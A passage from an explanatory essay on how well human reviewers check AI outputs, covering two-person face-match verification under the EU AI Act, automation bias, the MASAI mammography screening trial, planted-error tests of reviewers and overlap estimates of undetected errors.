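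In two further experiments, each with 18 pairs, students worked alone, then together, then alone again. On a standard set of faces, pairs were right 93.9 percent of the time, compared with 90.6 percent for their better members working alone beforehand, a difference that could be due to chance. On harder photographs of male models, the scores were 86.7 and 80.6 percent, a statistically significant difference. Both comparisons probably understate the benefit of working in pairs, because the researchers identified the better members from scores on just 20 or 30 decisions, and luck raised some of those scores.

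These students shared a screen and agreed on an answer, whereas the Act requires separate verifications and gives each person a veto. A veto reduces wrongly accepted matches but increases wrongly rejected ones. The accuracy figures combine both errors, so they don't show how many wrong matches the legal procedure would stop. The lack of discussion under the Act may matter little, since averaging separate ratings worked about as well as discussion in the Dallas face-matching study.

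### How the system's match sways both people

The students in these experiments judged the faces without any computer output, whereas people who verify matches under Article 14(5) see a case only after the system has proposed a match.

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an early experiment with a fictitious algorithm that labelled 60 percent of face pairs correctly, labelled 20 percent wrongly, and left the rest unresolved. People were less accurate when the label was wrong, and they followed the labels even when told to ignore them. The paper's own study found that people rely on such systems more under time pressure. This is a concern for the two-person rule because, under Recital 73, verification should also cause no unnecessary delay.

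*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias* reports that automated matches help people notice rare mismatches but also bias their judgments. It cites an experiment by Barragan and colleagues in which the bias was stronger when the nose and mouth were covered.

A colleague's opinion can influence a reviewer's judgment just as a computer's can. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces looked. Some first saw a decision, supposedly made by either a computer or a person, about whether the faces matched. The decision influenced their ratings in both cases.

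When a face recognition system proposes a match, both verifiers become more likely to accept it, and the second becomes more likely still after seeing that the first confirmed it. If seeing the system's match raised each verifier's acceptance of wrong matches from 14 to 30 percent, the share that both accepted would rise from 2 to 9 percent, even if neither saw the other's answer. An organisation could weaken the system's influence by mixing in pairs of faces that it knows don't match, so that verifiers can't assume every case is a match.

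Article 14 also says that the people overseeing a high-risk system should be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. Awareness may not be enough to prevent over-reliance, since *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) discusses a trial in which wrong AI advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

### AI in place of a second radiologist

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, describe the AI-supported procedure:

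1. The AI system scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer, with about a tenth of the women at each score.
2. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start.
3. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists first read the images without these marks and then turned them on.
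4. A radiologist who was unsure could refer the case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together whether to recall the woman for further tests.

The system never cleared or recalled anyone by itself, but the radiologists had instructions to recall women with scores in the top 1 percent unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In both groups, whenever two radiologists read a mammogram, the second could see the first one's assessment, as is standard in that region.

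The next table combines the screening results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the two-year follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are cancers doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, before the next screening or within two years.

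| | Standard double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 765 | 772 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of all known cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |

AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers and recalled only seven more women without cancer. Detection seems to have improved, since recalling women more readily would normally have produced many more false alarms.

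The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The plausible range ran from 35 percent fewer cancers with AI support to 18 percent more, just within the researchers' limit of a 20 percent increase. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported reading was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

Interval cancers are an imperfect count of misses. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which only 20 to 30 percent of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram, so radiologists could not necessarily have caught the rest. The count also excludes overlooked cancers that grow too slowly to appear within two years. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet by the end of the follow-up doctors had found about 420 in the AI-supported group and 355 in the double-reading group. Some of the gap may be chance,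 but double reading probably also left undetected dozens of cancers that are not included in its 26 percent miss rate. Finding them is not always a benefit, because some might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI doesn't isolate the second radiologist's effect, because the trial removed the second radiologist from most readings and added AI to all of them. Lång and colleagues cite a separate analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one more cancer for about every 2,300 extra readings. In MASAI, the AI-supported group had 1.4 more cancers detected per 1,000 women than the double-reading group.

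Sorting the mammograms may itself have helped. In earlier studies of the same system, 87 to 90 percent of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If screening finds five cancers per 1,000 women, about 4 percent of women with that score have a detectable cancer, compared with less than 0.1 percent of the rest. Radiologists reading the top-scoring mammograms therefore had good reason to look closely. Those reading the rest worked alone and almost never saw a cancer, conditions in which the low-prevalence effect should be strongest.

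All 16 radiologists worked at one unit and used one AI system, so other programmes may get different results. The radiologists also knew which group each woman was in.

### Who sees what, and who decides

Breast screening programmes can also keep both radiologists and add AI as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which the radiologists could not see the AI result while reading. If the AI system's score exceeded a set level, the case went to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The researchers found this arrangement superior to conventional reading.

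*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined breast screening in which either a radiologist or an AI system marked the images first. A second radiologist then saw the marks and could accept them, dismiss them or add more. For half of the 220 women, the second radiologist knew whether the marks came from a radiologist or the AI system.

| Arrangement | What reviewers can see | Who decides |
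|---|---|---|
| Article 14(5) | The system's match, and possibly the other person's answer | Both people must confirm |
| MASAI, standard reading | The second radiologist sees the first one's assessment | Radiologists, with a consensus meeting for difficult cases |
| MASAI, AI-supported reading | The AI score from the start and its marks at the end; a second radiologist also sees the first one's assessment | As in standard reading |
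| ScreenTrustCAD | Radiologists don't see the AI result while reading | A consensus meeting, if the AI score is high enough |

A firm could copy the MASAI approach by having an AI system score each document for the risk of an error and sending only the riskiest tenth to two readers. This would work only if the scores picked out most of the faulty documents. An AI checker that overlooks omissions would give incomplete documents low scores, so only one person would read them. The firm could test the scores by having two people read a random sample of the low-scoring documents.

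Success in screening may not carry over to reviewing text. Sánchez concludes that AI help has improved doctors' performance at detection tasks such as screening, but not at open-ended diagnosis. The evidence on diagnosis comes from one trial with GPT-4, now an old model. Doctors scored 76 percent with its help and 74 percent without it, while the model alone scored 92 percent. An accurate partner helps little if the person reviewing the case doesn't recognise when the partner is right.

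### Measuring the gain with planted errors

An organisation doesn't have to infer its own miss rates from radiologists or students. It can plant errors in documents that it has already checked carefully and count how many get through:

1. Choose errors like the ones the AI system makes, including altered figures, plausible inventions and omissions, and keep a list of them.
2. Leave other documents untouched, to measure false alarms.
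3. Randomly assign the documents to single reviewers or pairs, and give both the same total working time.
4. Have each member of a pair submit a separate list before they confer.
5. Have someone who doesn't know how many people reviewed each document score the final results.
6. Restore the correct text before anyone uses the documents.

If each member of a pair reads for 20 minutes, a single reviewer should get 40. Time spent merging lists and settling disagreements counts towards the pair's total. The firm should also test its usual arrangement, one person reading for 20 minutes. Invented results might look like this for 100 documents with 20 planted errors:

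| | Minutes per document | Errors missed, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, usual time | 20 | 6 |
| One reviewer, double time | 40 | 4 |
| Two reviewers, including time to merge their lists | 40 | 3 |

The pair lets through three fewer errors than the usual arrangement. Two of those three are caught because of the extra time, which one person could have provided, and only one is caught because there is a second person.

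The same figures help a firm judge whether a second reviewer is worth the extra time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes a break-even figure for AI tools that save time but let through more errors, which is the time saved divided by the number of extra errors. For a second reviewer, the firm can divide the extra time by the number of errors prevented. Here the pair spends 2,000 extra minutes to prevent three errors, or about 11 hours per error, which is worthwhile if an error that gets through takes longer than that to put right. For the single reviewer with double time, the figure is nearly 17 hours.

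Reviewing can also use up much of the time that AI saves. Lijo calculates that in GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI systems on professional tasks, the time needed to review every output limits the speedup from GPT-5 to 3.6 times. A second full review would halve that limit to 1.8 times.

### How many errors to plant

A small test can easily give a misleading result. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 30 to 15 percent, a firm needs about 120 planted errors for single reviewers and another 120 for pairs. Detecting a fall from 30 to 20 percent takes about 290 for each. These figures are minimums because results for errors in the same document or read by the same person aren't fully independent.

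Reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare (the low-prevalence effect), so planted errors should ideally be as rare as real ones. But if only one document in 20 contains an error, a test with 120 errors takes 2,400 documents for each arrangement. Most firms will have to plant errors more often than that and accept that reviewers will probably miss more in ordinary work than in the test.

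Reviewers' beliefs about the AI system may also affect miss rates. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer checked short briefs that another AI system had drafted from company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment doesn't show how people would respond, but a firm that tells staff a new model is almost never wrong should measure their miss rates again afterwards.

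Reviewers may also check more carefully if they know about the test, as people did in the chemical plant experiments when they expected individual feedback. A one-off test could then overstate their usual performance. If the firm keeps planting a few errors, the extra care becomes part of normal reviewing.

Planted errors measure how well people review, but they don't show how many real errors remain. To estimate that number, the firm can take a random sample of documents that have passed review and check them exhaustively against their sources. By Lijo's formula, the firm must check about 300 documents and find no errors to be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent contain one.

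### Estimating what both reviewers missed

Two separate lists of real errors also allow a rough estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose reviewer A finds 12 errors in a report and reviewer B finds 10, with 6 on both lists. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 errors.

B found 6 of A's 12 errors, or half. If B is equally good at finding the errors that A missed, B's 10 errors are also half of the total, which must then be 20:

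estimated total = (A's errors × B's errors) / errors on both lists = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

So about four errors remain unfound. With numbers this small, the estimate is very sensitive to the overlap. With five errors in common instead of six, the estimate would be 24 errors in total and seven unfound, and with seven in common, about 17 and two.

The formula also assumes that the reviewers worked separately and that everything on their lists is a real error. If two of the errors that only A reported turn out to be false alarms, the estimated total drops from 20 to about 17. The firm should therefore check each item before doing the calculation.

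The most serious problem is that some errors are hard for everyone. In the earlier example of 80 easy errors and 20 hard ones, each reviewer finds 79 on average, and about 72.7 of those are on both lists. The formula gives

(79 × 79) / 72.7 = 85.9

The reviewers have found about 85.3 different errors between them. Nearly 15 remain, although the estimate suggests fewer than one. The two lists agree so well because both consist almost entirely of easy errors, so their agreement does not show that the review was thorough.

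When reviewers have different weaknesses, the estimate is too high instead of too low. In the example where one reader compared figures and the other judged categories, each again finds 79 of 100 errors, but only about 60 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 104, which would leave about six errors unfound, although the true number is fewer than two.

The firm can use its planted errors to check the estimate. If pairs miss 30 percent of planted errors but the overlap formula puts the figure at only 5 percent, the reviewers probably tend to miss the same errors, and the formula will also underestimate how many real errors they miss. Neither method reveals errors that no reviewer can find and nobody thought to plant, so the firm should include any client-reported errors in its next test.

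The same approach would work for face matches under Article 14(5). A company could plant pairs of lookalikes among the real matches and use the logs kept under the Act to record each person's answer. The share of planted pairs that both people confirmed would show how often the two-person check fails.
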